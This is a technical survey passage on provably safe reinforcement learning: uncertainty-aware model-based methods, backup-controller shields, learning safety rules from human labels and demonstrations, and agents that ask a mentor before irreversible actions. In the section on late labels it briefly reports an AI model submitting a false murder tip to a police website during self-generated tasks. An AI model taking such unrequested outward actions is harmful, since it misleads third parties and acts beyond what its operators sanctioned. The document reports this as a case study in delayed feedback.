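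A random function is very unlikely to be that accurate. Even if each of a sample's four components had a 1% chance of being close enough, all four would be close enough in only one sample in 100 million. By the same arithmetic as the $3/n$ rule for clean records, the robot would need about 300 million samples to be 95% sure of having a good one. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their experiments with Gaussian processes, which would give 95% confidence only if about one sample in ten were close enough. They acknowledge that the theoretical number can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

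SBSRL also replaces the separate exploration phase with a constraint. The agent maximises reward from the first episode, but the policy it runs must pass through states whose total uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If the most rewarding policy is informative enough, the constraint has no effect. When no safe policy meets the threshold, uncertainty about the dynamics is low enough along every policy the agent can certify, so it stops exploring. The agent can check this stopping condition, whereas the damage-signal agent has no stopping rule it can check when the smallest probability is unknown.

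Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after on the order of $\gamma^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, with a constant that depends on the task. The final policy is near-optimal among policies that the agent can reach from its initial safe policies through a continuous series of safe ones. The agent may not reach a better policy if unsafe policies lie in between, as with the drone's second island.

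On the pendulum, SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe with three or five episodes of pure exploration. It also met the safety limit in every episode on both the pendulum and the cart-pole. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks. The two versions differ only in how they treat uncertainty, so this result supports the central idea.

### Handing control to a cautious policy

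SOOPER can try an ambitious policy because it keeps a cautious one ready. Suppose the robot may do 10 euros of damage in expectation on a delivery and has already done 4. Before each action, it forecasts the highest expected damage from taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the forecast is 5 euros, the total is 9 and the robot may proceed. If the forecast is 7, the cautious policy chooses the action instead. (The theorem also discounts later costs.)

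To avoid searching over all plausible models, SOOPER computes the forecast with the average model and adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step. The penalty is the uncertainty multiplied by

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma_d}{1-\gamma_d}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $\gamma_d$ is the discount factor and $\bar{C}$ is the larger of the maximum step cost and the kernel's maximum value. With $\gamma_d = 0.99$, $\bar{C} = 1$, four components, $\beta = 6.5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is about 19,000. An uncertainty of just 0.001 then adds 19 to the cost of a step that can really cost at most 1. A robot that followed the formula exactly would leave nearly every decision to the cautious policy until its model was extremely accurate.

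The agent trains its ambitious policy inside the learned model, where unsafe behaviour does no damage. A simulated run ends whenever the real robot would have to hand control to the cautious policy, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would get from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid the handover when it can get more reward by continuing. A bonus for visiting uncertain states also makes it gather data.

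Wendl and colleagues prove that total regret over $N$ episodes grows no faster than about $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ is the information gain. For common smooth kernels, $\Gamma$ grows only as a power of a logarithm, so the average regret per episode goes to zero. ActSafe's theorem does not bound how much reward the agent loses while exploring.

This result requires the cautious policy's expected future cost to be no higher than the best policy's from every state, which is a stronger condition than being safe from the usual starting point. For the delivery robot, a policy that keeps to the north wall would also have to be good at getting away from the stairs, even though it would never go near them by itself. Wendl and colleagues also require the best policy to meet the limit with a margin, which may be arbitrarily small.

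### When the backup policy carries the guarantee

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) relies even more heavily on a prepared policy. The engineer supplies a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves under that controller, regardless of disturbances. A learned policy proposes each action. A shield, which is a program that can override the policy, predicts what would happen if the system took that action and then used the backup controller for $N$ steps. The shield allows the action if the predicted states stay within the safety limits and end inside the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

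If the check at each step $t$ fails with probability at most $\epsilon_t$, a run of $T$ steps is safe with probability at least $1 - \sum_t \epsilon_t$. The learned policy can be any neural network, because the proof depends only on the checks and the backup controller.

For these checks, Goodall and Belardinelli predict several steps ahead by approximating the uncertainty as Gaussian at each step, and the theorem assumes that the resulting error is negligible. The predicted regions are also too small. Each should contain the state with probability $1-\epsilon_t$, but the formula for its size is correct only for a state with one component. For a state with 11 components and $\epsilon_t = 0.0001$, the region contains a normally distributed state only about 76% of the time. The formula gives the right risk of crossing one straight boundary, but for a robot with several boundaries and many predicted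 steps, those risks have to be added up.

In ten simulated environments, the shielded agent had a perfect safety record at the end of training. Two standard algorithms that limit only the expected cost did worse. One of them, PPO with a penalty on cost, was never safe in three of the environments with obstacles or speed limits. However, the shielded agent committed violations early in training, before its Gaussian processes were calibrated. The theorem assumes they are calibrated, so it doesn't cover this period.

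The most revealing test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for staying upright and for moving forward. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and collected the full 1,000 points for doing so, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller and the small region in which it is known to work. They designed that controller using a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics, so the dynamics weren't entirely unknown. An engineer with a new machine would need another source for this knowledge.

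### Learning without resets

A robot that can't be reset must end every plan somewhere it can continue from. With SageDynX, the robot starts in a known safe region, where a given controller can keep it indefinitely. SageDynX runs a plan only if the robot would stay within its limits and end in the safe region under every plausible model and every possible disturbance. In practice, the robot replans as soon as it has learned something useful, so it rarely needs to return to the safe region, although it always has a safe way back.

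Exploration is harder here than on a grid, because a robot that doesn't know its own dynamics can't be sure of reaching the place where it wants to take a measurement. Prajapat and colleagues solve this by choosing a safe plan that would reach a very uncertain state under at least one plausible model. If the robot arrives there or close by, it gets an informative measurement. If it ends up somewhere else, the model must have been inaccurate along the way, so the data the robot has already collected is informative.

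For this argument to work, the planned uncertainty has to be larger than anything that small errors and noise could explain. Let $\varepsilon_c$ be the uncertainty at which a measurement counts as informative and $\tilde\eta$ the largest possible disturbance. The robot must aim for an uncertainty of at least

$$\varepsilon_d = \varepsilon_c + L_w\,(\varepsilon_c + \tilde\eta)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(L+L_w)^k,$$

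where $H$ is the number of steps in the plan, and $L$ and $L_w$ limit how fast the dynamics and the uncertainty change between nearby states. With $L = 1.1$, $L_w = 0.1$ and both $\varepsilon_c$ and $\tilde\eta$ at 0.01, $\varepsilon_d$ is about 0.38 for a 20-step plan and about 15 for a 40-step plan. If positions are in metres, a robot with the longer plan would stop exploring while its predictions for a single step could still be off by several metres. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for short plans, or for systems in which nearby paths don't drift apart.

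The robot stops learning when a pessimistic estimate of its best safe plan is close enough to an optimistic one. With high probability, this happens within a finite number of rounds, and the robot never breaks a limit during or after learning. The theorem also assumes that the robot can steer between any two states in the safe region within a fixed time, that it already knows the dynamics there quite accurately, and that the noise has a strict upper limit. It guarantees performance only over the length of one plan.

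Prajapat and colleagues also prove that, for a common smooth kernel and $n_x$ state components, any algorithm needs on the order of $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{n_x/2}$ samples in the worst case. SageDynX needs at most about $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2n_x}$. They describe the two bounds as close, but for a car with four state components and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the logarithmic factor in the second is almost 10,000 times as large as in the first.

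"Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Dynamics and Safety Requirements" tests SageDynX on a simulated drone that has to trace a heart shape despite aerodynamic disturbances, and on a simulated racing car. In ten runs of each task, its regret was at most about a tenth that of two alternatives, one that never updated its model and one that explored for 500 or 1,000 steps before attempting the task. Computing a sequence of commands for the car took about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough to do while driving.

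### What the neural-network versions leave out

Exact Gaussian processes are too slow for camera images or millions of steps. For larger tasks, ActSafe, SBSRL and SOOPER use an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data, and treat disagreement among the networks as uncertainty. No theorem shows that the resulting error band contains the true dynamics. The networks can agree on a wrong prediction, and the agent would then estimate low uncertainty where it needs to be careful.

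Besides using an ensemble, ActSafe's large-scale version adds a penalty for disagreement to the cost instead of computing the worst case over all plausible models. As and colleagues tune the size of that penalty by experiment. Their optimiser keeps every intermediate policy within the limit only if its estimates are unbiased, which they can't ensure. They also replace the initial safe policy with a warm-up of 200,000 steps (200 episodes of 1,000 steps), which the safety guarantee doesn't cover because the agent collects data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour.

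After the warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations than earlier methods on navigation tasks with camera images, but it did not eliminate them. In one set of harder tasks, where the reward gave the agent little guidance, it broke the limit once. In another experiment, the agent trained in a simulator for 300,000 steps and then moved to a version with different motors and floor friction. It did not always stay safe after the move without the penalty for disagreement.

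Even the smaller experiments use a shortcut that the proof doesn't cover. In its main tests with Gaussian processes, SBSRL samples each step of a simulated path separately instead of drawing complete models, because this is faster and allows a direct comparison with ActSafe. Vignola and colleagues compared the shortcut with the method they analyse, and neither caused any violations. A third version, which drew new models after every episode, slightly exceeded the limit on the cart-pole.

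Vignola and colleagues say that their neural-network version, which uses only five networks, "does not inherit the GP theorems". They report that it still stayed within the limit in every episode on five simulated tasks, with 25 training runs on each. The agent first learned from existing data, which could include unsafe behaviour. A similar algorithm without safety constraints broke the limit on some of the tasks. SOOPER also stayed within the limit on all five of its main simulated tasks. None of the three alternatives did, although all four methods started from the same cautious policy.

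Both teams then trained their agents on the real race car. The car receives 60 commands per second and has to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres. Delays in the motors and cameras make the task harder, so the SBSRL agent also uses recent measurements, which gives its model 45 inputs instead of nine.

SBSRL began with 25,000 recorded steps of safe driving, or about seven minutes, and then learned over 75 episodes in each of three runs. It earned more reward than the policy it started with and kept the cost within the limit. A version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. In five runs, SOOPER started with a policy from a simulator and roughly doubled its reward while also keeping the cost within the limit.

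In the SBSRL experiment, the cost is the kinetic energy that the car loses in collisions, and the limit is high enough that the car could hit the tyres lightly and still count as safe. Both teams report the average cost across runs, which can stay within the limit even if a single run exceeds it.

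## Learning the safety requirement from people's labels and demonstrations

A sensor can measure how hard a race car hits a barrier, but not whether the delivery robot has passed too close to somebody with a hot drink. The owner may recognise at once that the robot was too close but be unable to write the requirement as a formula. The robot then has to learn it from people, who can label actions as safe or unsafe or demonstrate safe behaviour.

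A person can judge an action before the robot takes it, so the robot can learn that the action is unsafe without an accident, which isn't possible with a damage signal.

### Acting only where every candidate agrees

In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) prove that an agent can learn a safety requirement from yes-or-no labels without ever taking an unsafe action. Between episodes, the agent can request a label for whether an action is safe in a state it has already visited. It can't request labels for other states because a state may be something like a camera image, and the images it will encounter aren't known in advance.

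The agent starts with a class of candidate requirements that includes the true one. It also knows a policy that always acts safely, such as standing still. Each label rules out the candidates that contradict it, and the agent takes an action only if all the remaining candidates allow it. If the labels are correct, the true requirement is never ruled out, so every action the agent takes is certain to be safe.

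Suppose people often stand in the corridor and leave the robot a gap of 0 to 2 metres. The robot can pass or wait. The owner considers it safe to pass if the gap is at least 1.1 metres. The robot isn't given this number, only the fact that the requirement is some minimum width. So far, the owner has labelled passing as safe at 1.6 metres and unsafe at 0.7 metres.

| Width of the gap | Remaining candidates | What the robot does |
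|---|---|---|
| 1.6 metres or more | All allow it to pass | Passes |
| 0.7 metres or less | All forbid it to pass | Waits |
| In between | Disagree | Waits, and asks for a label after the delivery |

If the robot meets a gap of 1.2 metres, it waits, although passing would have been safe. The owner then labels that width as safe, and the doubtful range shrinks from 0.9 metres to 0.5.

The robot needs fewer labels over time. If it starts with none and every width is equally likely, it asks for about 14 on average in its first 1,000 encounters and about five more in the next 9,000. After 1,000 encounters, the chance that the next gap is doubtful is about 0.2%. Numerical ratings would be more informative than labels. If the owner's rating rose linearly with the width and was zero at the limit, two exact ratings would determine the limit.

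### Looking for doubtful cases

In larger environments, the labels an agent can ask for depend on where it goes. An agent that simply pursued reward might rarely visit the states it was unsure about, and Bennett and colleagues explain that it's hard to guarantee how fast such an agent would learn. Their algorithm, SABRE, looks for doubtful states on purpose. It repeats these steps once for each of the $H$ steps in an episode:

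1. List the policies that every remaining candidate considers safe.
2. Use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find the policy on this list that visits doubtful states most often.
3. Run that policy for a batch of episodes, and ask for labels on the doubtful actions in the states it visited.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no policy on the list is likely to reach a doubtful state.

Each repetition settles one more step of the episode, so after $H$ of them the agent has few doubts left about anything a safe policy might do. It then maximises reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its final policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe one, and the number of labels is at most of order

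$$|A|\,H^2\, d_\Pi\, d_\theta^2\, d_{VC}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Here $d_{VC}$ measures how varied the candidates are and is 1 for a simple threshold. The number $d_\theta$ describes how quickly doubt disappears as labels accumulate, and $d_\Pi$ describes how many policies it takes to cover everywhere the agent can safely go. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 triples this bound, while the bound on the number of episodes grows at least a hundredfold.

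The bound is useful only when there are too many states to list. For the delivery robot's floor, its first three factors alone multiply to about 14,000 if $d_\Pi$ is the number of squares, but the owner could label all 72 square-action pairs in an afternoon.

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small simulated task with four actions and five steps per episode. One path gave high reward but little information about safety, and another gave low reward but more information. In 7,000 episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions, asked for labels on about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, and ended with a near-optimal policy. An ordinary algorithm reached a similar reward after taking many unsafe actions.

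Labels apply to actions rather than outcomes. On the slippery floor, the owner might accept the 0.04% chance of a fall and label every move on the wall route as safe. The robot could then deliver parcels, which the barrier method forbids. But the guarantee would then rule out only actions that the owner considers unsafe, and would no longer rule out falls.

A wrong label can cause a permanent error. If the owner mistakenly labels a gap of 0.9 metres as safe, all the remaining candidates allow the robot to pass at 0.9 metres or more. They all treat gaps between 0.9 and 1.1 metres as safe, so the robot never asks about those gaps again.

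### When people disagree

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* allows for noisy labels. Its requirement is a limit on expected harm, and the agent never observes the harm itself, only people's yes-or-no judgements. The method assumes a known relationship between the margin of safety $x$ and the probability that a person calls a run acceptable, usually

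$$\Pr(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Safety is hardest to check near the limit, where people's judgements split almost evenly. A run that 73% of people accept has a margin of about 1, while one that 52.5% accept has a margin of about 0.1, and it takes roughly 1,500 judgements to tell 52.5% reliably from an even split.

The algorithm adds a penalty that grows without bound as the estimated margin approaches zero, and it keeps each change to the policy small enough that the margin stays positive. It also tries slight random variations of its policy to learn which changes help. With high probability, every policy it runs, including these variations, meets the limit. The agent must start from a policy known to be safe with some slack, and small changes to the policy must have only small effects.

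The number of judgements grows like $\varepsilon^{-8} + d^5\varepsilon^{-7}$ for a policy with $d$ adjustable parameters. The paper emphasises that the leading term doesn't depend on $d$, but the second term is larger unless $\varepsilon$ is below $1/d^5$. With one parameter for each of the delivery robot's 72 square-action pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about $2 \times 10^{16}$ judgements, ignoring constants and logarithms. The experiments, on a synthetic task and a language-model task, used far fewer. In both, the method stayed within its limits throughout training, while an existing method repeatedly broke them but came closer to the best reward.

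The estimated margin also depends on the assumed relationship between margin and acceptance rate. If people are lenient and accept 60% of runs exactly at the limit, the formula gives those runs a margin of 0.4 when their true margin is zero.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) gives a guarantee only for the finished language model and doesn't limit harm during training. Its method trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the test can't show with high confidence that expected harm is within the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model.

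### Learning from safe demonstrations

People can also show the agent safe behaviour before it starts, rather than on request as a mentor does. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies demonstrators who have different goals but obey the same limits, like drivers who take different routes under the same traffic rules. The agent doesn't know the goals or the limits, but it knows a list of features, such as speed or distance to other cars, and assumes that each limit applies to a weighted sum of them.

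Let $f(\pi)$ be the expected feature totals of policy $\pi$. From demonstrations $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$, the agent certifies every policy for which

$$f(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i f(\pi_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i = 1.$$

These are the policies whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals. If every demonstrator stays within a limit on expected cost, so does every one of these policies.

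Suppose one person steering the delivery robot averages 1 scrape and 6 minutes in the main corridor, and another averages 3 scrapes and 2 minutes. The agent can certify a policy that averages 2 scrapes and 4 minutes, which is halfway between them, but not one that averages 1 scrape and 2 minutes, although any owner would prefer it.

The agent can't certify the better policy because nobody has told it that scrapes are bad. Both demonstrations satisfy an absurd requirement, that twice the number of scrapes plus the number of minutes must be at least 8, but the new policy scores only 4 and would violate it. Lindner and colleagues prove that for every policy outside the certified set, some requirement is consistent with all the demonstrations but forbids that policy, so no method can safely certify more policies without further assumptions. If the designer could add that fewer scrapes and less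 time in the corridor never make a policy less safe, the agent could certify the better policy.

If the demonstrations are varied, the certified set eventually becomes large enough for the agent to stay inside it without losing reward. The limits define a straight-edged region of allowed feature totals, and if rewards are also weighted sums of features, at least one optimal policy has its totals at a corner. The theorem assumes that each demonstrator acts optimally for their own goal and that the agent's tasks come from the same distribution as those goals. For a region with four corners, it requires 349 demonstrations for a 95% chance that the agent loses no reward by staying inside the certified set. For 100 corners, it requires about 15,000.

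The bound is much larger when demonstrators only tend to choose better policies, a case Lindner and colleagues also analyse. For two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a moderate tendency ($\beta = 1$ in their model), it is about 2 billion demonstrations for four corners. The certified set is safe regardless of how many demonstrations there are or how good the demonstrators' choices are, as long as the demonstrations are safe and the agent knows their feature totals. If the agent has to estimate the totals from recorded runs, a certified policy may exceed the limits slightly.

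The agent still has to find the best policy in the certified set. Lindner and colleagues use a standard constrained learning algorithm, which may run policies outside the set during training. An algorithm like OptPess-LP can stay safe throughout training, but it needs a known safe policy to do so. A random mixture of the demonstrators' policies could serve as that policy, because it usually meets the inferred limits with some slack.

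In experiments on 10 by 10 grids, the method consistently returned safe policies, while methods that explained the demonstrations by a reward alone did not. One reason is that the best policy under a limit may need to choose actions at random, which is never necessary when maximising a reward alone. In a simulated road junction, the method needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When its optimiser couldn't find a policy inside the certified set, the car stopped before the junction. The reward-based methods mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the goal.

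### Learning a rule with deadlines

Some requirements concern the order and timing of events, such as "reach the desk within 20 steps and stay off the stairs". Yifru and Baheri (2023), in *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn such a rule and a policy together. They write rules in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can express deadlines and measure by how much a run satisfies or breaks a rule.

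Their method starts with 1,000 random runs that an expert labels as safe or unsafe. An evolutionary algorithm generates many rules, keeps those that best separate safe runs from unsafe ones, and combines and mutates them. Q-learning then trains a policy to satisfy the best rule. The expert labels runs of this policy, and the cycle repeats.

| Grid | Unsafe runs in the first batch | Unsafe runs in the last batch |
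|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| 8 by 8 | 86.7% | 4.3% |
| 10 by 10 | 91.4% | 11.1% |

(A program that knew the true rule played the expert, and a run that failed to reach its goal also counted as unsafe.)

Yifru and Baheri's theorem concerns convergence in the limit, not safety during learning, and its proof relies on the usual condition for Q-learning, under which the agent keeps trying unsafe actions. They argue that the rule converges if the policy does, and vice versa, but this doesn't establish that either converges. They also bound the final policy's error, but only in terms of lost reward, and the bound adds up three assumed sources of error with constants that they don't derive.

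### Requirements that fit the same data

Suppose a strict requirement and a lenient one both fit all the agent's labels and demonstrations, but only the lenient one allows a certain untried action. As with the two doors, the agent can't tell from its data which is true. Taking the action is a violation if the strict requirement is true, while skipping it forgoes the action's reward if the lenient one is true. A label for that action would show which requirement is true, but it helps only if the agent can ask for it before acting.

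A theorem can guarantee both safety and reward only if it assumes a limited set of possible requirements, and the guarantee depends on the true requirement being in that set. Suppose the robot must not pass through gaps in the corridor wider than 1.8 metres, because they occur only when somebody has opened a fire door. The robot considers only requirements that set a minimum width, so it cannot represent this rule. Once the owner has labelled a gap of 1.6 metres as safe, every remaining candidate allows the robot to pass through a gap of 1.9 metres, which is unsafe.

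If all widths are equally likely, the robot breaks the rule on one encounter in ten for as long as it operates. It never requests labels for these gaps, because all its remaining candidates give them the same label. Bennett and colleagues call it a major limitation that their safety guarantee holds only if the class contains the true requirement. An owner could check the class by sometimes labelling actions for which the robot would not request a label. A single "unsafe" label at 1.9 metres would contradict every remaining candidate and reveal the mistake.

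A larger class makes this failure less likely but slows learning. If the candidates had both a minimum and a maximum width, the robot would ask before passing through any gap wider than those already labelled safe. If the class contained every possible labelling of states and actions, a label for one state would provide no information about any other. An agent that sees a slightly different camera image each time would then never get beyond its initial safe policy.

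*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) needs no candidate class because it gives a different guarantee. A person watches runs of a fixed policy, possibly in simulation, and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The system then warns whenever the robot comes close enough to a state where somebody stopped an earlier run. It sets this distance using the fact that, if past and future unsafe runs come from the same distribution, the next one is equally likely to take any rank when they are all ordered by how unusual they are. With 19 stopped runs, the system can guarantee that it will miss at most 5% of future unsafe runs on average.

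The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a system that warned in every state would satisfy it. It also doesn't limit harm while people collect the examples. The robot may fail in new ways if its policy changes, and the old examples then no longer guarantee the same rate of warnings.

### When the label arrives late

SABRE receives its labels between episodes, and the damage-signal methods receive a signal of any harm right after each action. But the people who could report harm may not know about it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days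 later, because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of the incidents the company had found as minimal.

This case violates the assumption that a correct safety label reaches the learner promptly. It doesn't test the theorems, because the model wasn't running any of these algorithms.

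How much a delay matters depends on what the agent does in the meantime. SABRE avoids doubtful actions until it has their labels, so late labels would slow its learning but not make it unsafe. A robot that tries actions until it receives a damage signal would have more accidents. For example, if it chose among ten grips at random and each signal arrived 1,000 parcels late, a grip that drops half its parcels would cause about 50 more drops before the robot discarded it.

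Missing labels are more dangerous if the agent counts an action as safe because nobody complained. Such an agent would have recorded the false tip as safe, and under SABRE's rule for eliminating candidates, that one record would permanently rule out the true requirement.

Even when people complain promptly, they may object to a whole run without identifying the action that caused the problem. *TraCeS* (2025) uses labels on complete runs to learn how much each step contributed to a violation. The agent still has to finish an unsafe run before anybody can label it.

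## Asking a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

SABRE's robot can wait when it is unsure and get its labels between deliveries. Some agents can do neither. A car at speed has no harmless action available, and an agent that nobody resets may not survive its first serious mistake. Such an agent can still be safe if it can call a mentor before it acts. The difficulty is knowing when to call, because an agent that asks at every step is as safe as the mentor but saves the mentor no work.

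In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can solve this problem in general, but that one can if the mentor's policy is simple enough. Their 2025 paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extends the positive result to MDPs with irreversible dynamics and no resets.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

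At each of $T$ steps, the agent observes its situation $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The agent's chance of surviving the whole run is therefore the product of its payoffs. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the agent's regret is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

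If the mentor would survive with probability 99% and the agent survives with probability 96%, the regret is 0.03. Because regret is measured against the mentor, an agent with low regret is safe only if the mentor is. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error at each step survives a million steps with probability 37%, so an agent with a regret of 0.03 survives them with probability 34%. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor for a high-stakes use is nearly always safe, it may be better not to build the system.

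The goal is for the expected regret to go to zero as $T$ grows, and for the share of steps at which the agent asks the mentor for help to go to zero too, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient.

The agent never observes its payoffs. A robot that has just passed the stairs knows that it didn't fall, but not whether its chance of falling was zero or 1%. It learns only from the mentor's answers, and it needs some way to apply an answer to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

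$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The left side is the change in the chance of survival if the agent, in situation $x$, copies what the mentor would do in situation $x'$. The more similar the two situations are, the less the agent can lose by copying. This condition resembles the Lipschitz assumption used to expand safe regions. If the payoffs are Lipschitz and the mentor always takes the best action, local generalization holds with twice the Lipschitz constant.

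### Why rare questions are not enough

Local generalization alone is not enough to keep the agent safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with it, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1 for any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than $T$. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in an environment where the mentor is certain to avoid one.

To see how the proof works, suppose a robot works in a gallery with two lanes. At each step it is placed at a new random position between 0 and 1 along the gallery and must choose a lane. The gallery has $f$ sections of equal length. In each section, one lane is completely safe. The other has a risk that is zero at both ends of the section and rises at rate $L$ to a peak of $L/(2f)$ in the middle. The mentor knows which lane is safe in every section, but a separate coin toss decided this for each one,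 so an answer about one section gives no information about the others.

The robot needs to ask the mentor only one question to learn the correct lane for a whole section. In sections where it hasn't asked, it chooses the wrong lane half the time on average, whatever its algorithm.

The number of sections has to be larger than the number of questions, or the robot could ask once in every section and never make a mistake. But it also has to be much smaller than $T$. In a short section the risk has little room to rise, because it can change only at rate $L$ and must be back at zero by the next boundary. With $f = T$, even a robot that always chose the wrong lane at the worst possible point would survive with probability

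$$\left(1-\frac{L}{2T}\right)^T \approx e^{-L/2},$$

or 61% for $L = 1$. The table shows roughly how likely the robot is to survive a million steps with 10,000 questions and $L = 1$, if it never wastes a question on a section it already knows.

| Sections | Sections without an answer | Highest risk in the wrong lane | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 1 in 20,000 | 100% |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 4% |
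| 100,000 | 90,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 1 in 2 million | 88% |

The proof sets $f$ to about $\sqrt{QT}$, or 100,000 in this example, where $Q$ is the number of questions. If $Q$ grows more slowly than $T$, then $f$ grows faster than $Q$ but more slowly than $T$. Eventually nearly all sections have no answer, and the robot visits each of them so often that its small risks add up to near-certain destruction. The result holds even if the robot knows $L$ and all its future positions.

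The theorem covers the limit, but the gallery is also dangerous when the robot asks at ordinary rates. With twice as many sections as questions, the robot's chance of survival is about $e^{-T/(32Q)}$ for $L = 1$. If it asks once every 150 steps, it has about a 1% chance of surviving a long run.

### Following a learner in familiar situations

The robot fails in the gallery because the mentor's policy becomes more complicated as $T$ grows. If the mentor instead kept left before some point and kept right after it, the robot would need to learn only one number. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn, and they allow two versions of this condition.

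In one version, the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right. In the other, the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every combination of answers. This version also requires the situations to be "smooth", meaning that no group of them is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a fixed baseline distribution. The class of policies that change lane once has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing positions ever closer to the change.

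The agent combines an ordinary learner with a check for unfamiliar situations. At each step it does the following:

1. The learner predicts what the mentor would do, based on earlier answers.
2. The agent finds the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that situation is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks and does what the mentor shows.
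4. Otherwise, it follows the prediction.

To train the learner, the agent also asks the mentor at randomly chosen steps. In the 2024 paper, the learner is a version of Hedge, a standard algorithm that gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of policies whose actions differ from the mentor's.

In step 2, the robot uses only the mentor's answers that match the prediction. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the learner predicts "left" at position 0.62. If the mentor once chose left at 0.6195, copying that answer adds a risk of at most $0.0005L$. If the mentor chose right in every nearby answer, the robot asks, however many answers it has from that part of the gallery. The loss at any step is therefore at most $L\varepsilon$, even if the prediction is wrong. The learner's role is to keep wrong predictions rare. The regret is at most the sum of the losses at individual steps,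 and so at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of wrong predictions.

Without local generalization, a simple policy class isn't enough. Suppose the mentor brakes in one stretch that covers a hundred-thousandth of the gallery and drives on everywhere else, and any action other than the mentor's is fatal. A robot that can ask 10,000 questions has about a 10% chance of asking one inside the stretch, but it will pass through about ten times in a million steps, so it has about a 90% chance of being destroyed. Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret again tends to 1 in this setting, although the policy class has a VC dimension of only 2. With local generalization, such a short stretch could add only a tiny risk per visit.

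For situations described by a single number, they also give an algorithm that works even when an adversary chooses every position. It divides the gallery into $g$ short intervals, asks once in each, and repeats that answer there. After $T/g$ steps in an interval, it cuts the interval in half and asks in any half that has no answer yet. Halving matters because an interval may contain the point where the mentor changes lanes, and a single answer would always be wrong on one side of that point.

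If the mentor's policy consists of at most $K$ stretches, each with a single action, the regret is at most $2LKT/g^2$ and the robot asks at most $5g$ questions. These bounds have no hidden constants. With one change of lane ($K = 2$), a million steps, $L = 1$ and $g = 10{,}000$, the regret is at most 0.04 and the robot asks at most 50,000 questions. If the gallery instead had 100,000 independent sections, the robot would have about a 46% chance of being destroyed with the same number of questions.

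### Questions and risk over a million steps

Plaut and colleagues (2025) build the agent through three reductions, each of which turns an algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder one. This lets them use any suitable learner instead of a particular version of Hedge.

The starting point is a learner that sees the mentor's action after every step and makes only a few mistakes. In the first reduction, the learner sees that action at only about $k$ randomly chosen steps out of $T$, so the bound on mistakes grows by a factor of about $T/k$. The second reduction adds the familiarity check, which limits the harm from each mistake to $L\varepsilon$ but requires extra questions in unfamiliar situations.

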